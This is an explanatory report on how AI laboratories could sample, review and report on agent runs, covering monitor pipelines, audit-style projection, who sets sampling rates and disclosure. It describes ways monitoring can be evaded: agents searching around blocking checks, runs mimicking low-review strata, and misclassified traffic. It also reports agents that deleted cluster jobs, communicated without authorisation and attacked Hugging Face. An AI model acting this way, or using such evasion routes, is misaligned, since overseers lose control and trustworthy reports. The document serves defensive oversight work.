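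Two AI monitors, or a monitor and a reviewer who reads its summaries, are much more likely to share a weakness, so a laboratory should then treat the capture-recapture estimate as a rough lower limit. The estimate is more credible when the two searches use different evidence, such as transcripts for one and network records for the other. Small counts also make it unstable. If two reviewers find six and five problem runs in a week, the estimate is 7.5 if four of the runs are the same and 10 if three are, so a laboratory would need to pool several months of results.

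The formula also misses cases that neither search could find. The agents that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster could not have appeared in any search of monitored traffic, so they would have added nothing to n₁, n₂ or *m*.

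## What a finding triggers and what to report

### Review before or after a run

Reviewing a run after it finishes is usually better than reviewing it before it starts, because the reviewer can see the complete logs, the compute the run used and the systems it contacted. This works well when the laboratory can undo any damage. For example, if a run writes wrong results to an internal database, someone can restore the old version a week later.

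Other damage becomes permanent within minutes. For example, an agent can email confidential data in seconds. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, divides the response time into three delays: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours.

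Sampling can't prevent irreversible harm, because most runs are not in the sample. Under the compromise allocation, the hypothetical laboratory reviews 32 of the 200 runs in stratum D. Even if it reviewed those 32 before the runs started and recognised every problem, about 25 of the stratum's 30 problem runs would go ahead. The laboratory should therefore review every run that could do irreversible harm before it starts. It must define these runs narrowly, since reviewing all of stratum D would use up its 200 weekly reviews. If 40 runs a week meet the definition, 160 reviews remain for the sample.

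Before a run starts, a reviewer sees only its plan, code and permissions, and may start approving plans out of habit. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the decisions a company reserves for people, then measuring how many the reviewers reject. Approved runs should also stay in the sampling frame, because an agent may depart from its plan.

Automated checks can act during a run. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a monitoring system that applies blocking checks to the most autonomous uses of agents. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that these checks generally stop one action at a time, so the agent can keep looking for a way around them. A laboratory could suspend any run after a few blocked actions until a person has reviewed it.

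The laboratory can also let a run's behaviour raise its chance of review and still know what that chance is. When someone submits a run, the system assigns it a secret random number between 0 and 1. The run enters the sample if the number is below its inclusion probability, which the system calculates from the plan at the start and again from the logs at the end. Suppose the plan puts a run in stratum A, where the probability is 0.45%, but the logs show network use like that of a run in stratum C, where it is 8.9%. Because the system compares the same number with both probabilities, the run's overall inclusion probability is the larger of the two, 8.9%.

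### What to do after a find

The laboratory should stop the run with the problem, if it is still going, and find the cause. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), the British and Irish edition of the international standard on audit sampling, similarly requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every error in a sample. If many errors share a feature, such as a location or a time period, auditors may examine every item with that feature.

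After a finding, a laboratory should first check the rest of the campaign, then search other campaigns for runs that share the likely cause, such as a template, agent model or faulty environment.

A finding can also raise the review rate for the whole stratum. Reviewers could read the remaining 168 runs in stratum D within a week, but the remaining 16,923 in stratum A would take them 85 weeks, so searching for the shared feature is the only practical way to follow up there.

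Follow-up takes a lot of staff time. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose reviewers handle about 50 cases a week. The backlog would take almost two years to clear. If a laboratory moves reviewers from its random sample to the incident, it loses the sample's estimate when it most needs it, so it should keep some trained staff in reserve.

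A serious finding also has to reach someone with the authority to stop the work. OpenAI staff saw their agents' unauthorised communication weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody escalated it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. One senior employee would be accountable for responding to the evaluators' findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar oversight body. If that failed, particularly serious concerns would go to a government body.

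### Keeping follow-up out of the estimate

Suppose reviewers find one problem run in stratum A, where each sampled run has a design weight of 221. They then read the rest of its campaign and find 12 more. The estimated number of problem runs in stratum A should remain 221, because reviewers found the other 12 through the follow-up, not the sample. If the laboratory gave those 12 the same weight, its estimate would rise to about 2,900. It should report them separately as known cases.

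The original run also keeps its weight if reviewers find that it was in the wrong stratum, as Hidiroglou advises for business surveys. If it belonged in stratum D, switching to that stratum's weight of 6.25 would reduce the estimate from 221 to 6, even though other mislabeled runs may still be in stratum A. The laboratory should correct the strata only for the next draw.

If the laboratory raises a sampling rate mid-week, it can treat the runs before and after the change as separate strata, each with its own weight. It should also decide in advance how long the higher rate will last, because people may be tempted to lower it after the first week without a finding.

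### How auditors project errors

ISA 530 requires auditors to project the monetary errors in a sample onto the whole population. If an auditor finds £2,000 of errors in a £100,000 sample from £1,000,000 of invoices, a simple projection gives £20,000 of errors in total. If the accounts are stratified, auditors project each stratum separately and add the results, much as a laboratory does with design weights. A later Irish edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022), still has sections on projecting errors and evaluating results.

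For tests of controls, which check only whether someone followed a procedure, the standard allows auditors to use the sample's error rate as the rate for the whole population. A laboratory's reviews resemble these tests, but the laboratory can do the same only if every run had the same chance of selection. In a risk-weighted sample, using the sample's error rate this way would greatly overstate the number of problem runs.

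Auditors may also leave an error out of the projection if it is an *anomaly*, meaning it is demonstrably not representative of the population. The FRC edition expects this to be extremely rare and requires extra work to show that the error doesn't affect other items. A laboratory should not use this exception, even when one finding in stratum A adds 221 to its estimate. If all 17 problem runs in stratum A had unrelated causes, each would look like an anomaly when reviewers found it, and a laboratory that excluded them all would estimate that the stratum had almost no problems. If the laboratory has good evidence that a finding was a one-off, it can publish a second estimate without it next to the first.

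The standard also counts a selected item as an error if the auditor can't examine it or find a suitable alternative test, for example because someone has lost the documents. A laboratory could likewise count a sampled run with missing logs as a problem run, and report how many there were. Otherwise, someone could easily get a run through review by deleting its log.

Auditors also decide beforehand how much error they can tolerate. If the projected error exceeds that amount, the sample doesn't provide a reasonable basis for a conclusion. They can then do more testing, or ask management to investigate and correct the accounts. Even a projection slightly below the limit is a warning, because the true error may exceed the limit.

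Suppose the invented laboratory sets its limit at 150 problem runs a week and estimates 89. With a standard error of 72, the upper 95% confidence bound is roughly 207, so one week's sample can't show that the true number is below 150. After four weeks with the same average, the upper bound would be about 148. A laboratory should compare its limit with the upper bound instead of the estimate.

### Who sets the rates

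Neither the research team nor the safety team should control the draw alone. Research teams have a reason to want low review rates, since reviews can delay their work. A safety team has a reason to send every review to stratum D if managers judge it by the number of problems it finds.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable arrangement, in which internal auditors report directly to the board and the head of internal audit proposes a risk-based plan for the board to approve. A laboratory's board could similarly approve the minimum sampling rate for each stratum and let the auditors draw the sample. Research teams could ask for extra reviews but could not remove a run from the sample.

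An auditor's formal independence may not be enough. Bodkin and colleagues warn that managers may press internal auditors to stay quiet before a release, and that external auditors may depend on the laboratory for income or access. The strongest remedy they discuss is a mandatory external audit by an auditor the laboratory can't choose.

The draw should also be unpredictable. If teams know that reviewers read runs on Mondays, they can take more care on Mondays. The auditors should keep the random numbers secret until the list of runs is final, and give an outsider a sealed copy before then. The outsider can then check that nobody repeated the draw until it produced a convenient sample.

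People and agents may still learn which features lower the chance of review. Under the compromise allocation, a run in stratum D is about 35 times as likely to be reviewed as one in stratum A. If half of the 30 problem runs in stratum D started to look like runs in stratum A, reviewers would find about 5.7 problem runs a week instead of 7.8. The laboratory would seem to be improving, although the number of problem runs had not changed. The weighted estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would rise from 72 to about 92.

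According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting at Anthropic could cause the monitoring system to misclassify an agent's traffic and make it much less likely to be monitored. A laboratory should rely on records that agents can't alter and keep the exact boundaries of its strata private. It should also be careful about using review results to train agents, because this could teach them to avoid the features that attract review rather than the behaviour that reviewers object to.

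### Comprehension audits

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed *comprehension audits*, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Auditors study the work, then question the team for up to about ninety minutes, much like a thesis examination. The team may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.

Auditors would choose some work themselves and select some at random or by stratified sampling. After studying work they chose themselves, they could decide not to audit it if they wrote down why, but they could not skip work from a required random or stratified sample. Any sample needs this rule, because letting reviewers drop cases that look harmless would bias the results. The proposal also calls for reporting coverage audits separately from audits prompted by signs of risk.

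The auditors prepare without telling the team and then give it short notice, so its members have little time to study. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly, or fails on critical systems, can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals should not face discipline, so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

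The number of audits limits what random selection can find. In the proposed pilot, two full-time auditors would conduct about two audits a week between them. At that pace, the 90 random audits needed for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure at a 5% failure rate would take most of a year. When failures are rare, the proposal relies on risk cues, which have the same weakness as other triage signals. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that stable figures for human attention do not prove good understanding.

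No frontier laboratory has piloted comprehension audits. The suggested trial would involve at least 22 audits, about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff time, excluding onboarding and setting up access. A trial with no failures could mean that staff understand their work or that the audits are poor at detecting gaps in understanding. Comprehension audits can't replace reviews of runs, because a researcher may fully understand an experiment that breaks the rules.

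### What laboratories disclose now

Outsiders have to infer even basic figures. Pistillo and colleagues combine Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags with its rate of one to two flags per thousand transcripts to estimate that the company's main platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If so, the 50 that reach human reviewers are at most one in a million.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders cannot judge how well such monitoring works from what companies publish. It identifies only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about it. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, a kind of seeded case in which a transcript is written to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the later filters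 pass them on to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees have flagged independently, which is little reassurance if employees notice only obvious cases.

The missing stages could greatly change the result. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of attacks, the filters keep 40% of those flags, and reviewers recognise 70% of the cases they see. Only about 22% of attacks would lead to a response, but the company could truthfully publish the 80% figure. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated its summaries or its human review, and that it sometimes changes filters without measuring how many true cases they lose.

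GovAI makes five recommendations to companies:

1. Report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review.
3. Report the share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they are meant to represent.

These recommendations are for automated monitoring, but a laboratory that samples runs could publish similar figures. The table shows what the invented laboratory might report after 12 weeks.

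| Figure | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Frame coverage | Share of independently recorded activity that matches a listed run | 294 of 300 network connections |
| Rate by stratum | Share of runs reviewed | A 0.45%, B 1%, C 8.9%, D 16% |
| Finds | Problem runs in the random sample, with follow-up finds listed separately | A 1, B 1, C 29, D 49, plus 12 from follow-up |
| Weighted estimate | Problem runs per week, with an interval | 79, roughly 40 to 120 |
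| Seeded cases caught | Share that reviewers recognised, by type of problem | 51 of 60 |

These figures are most useful together, since the 80 finds in the sample, for example, are hard to interpret without the review rates. The seeded cases suggest that reviewers miss about 15% of the problems in the runs they review, which would raise the estimate from 79 to about 94. The interval is also less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on a single find in stratum A. That find is compatible, at the 95% level, with as many as 87 problem runs a week in that stratum alone.

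Measuring frame coverage requires a record from outside the monitoring system. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored, but Charnock and colleagues note that the company's monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

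Seeded cases need two results, the share selected for review and the share of those in which reviewers recognize the planted flaw. Pistillo and colleagues propose a single figure, the share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and people. US airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens, but those screeners look at every bag. The laboratory reads only 1% of its runs, so most planted flaws would be missed because nobody drew the runs containing them, and the single figure would be a poor measure of how well reviewers recognize flaws.

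Publishing these figures could help someone who wants to avoid review. The laboratory can reduce that risk by releasing them after the quarter ends and leaving out the exact boundaries between strata. It could give those details to outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues propose that such evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The laboratory could redact sensitive information from that report, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.
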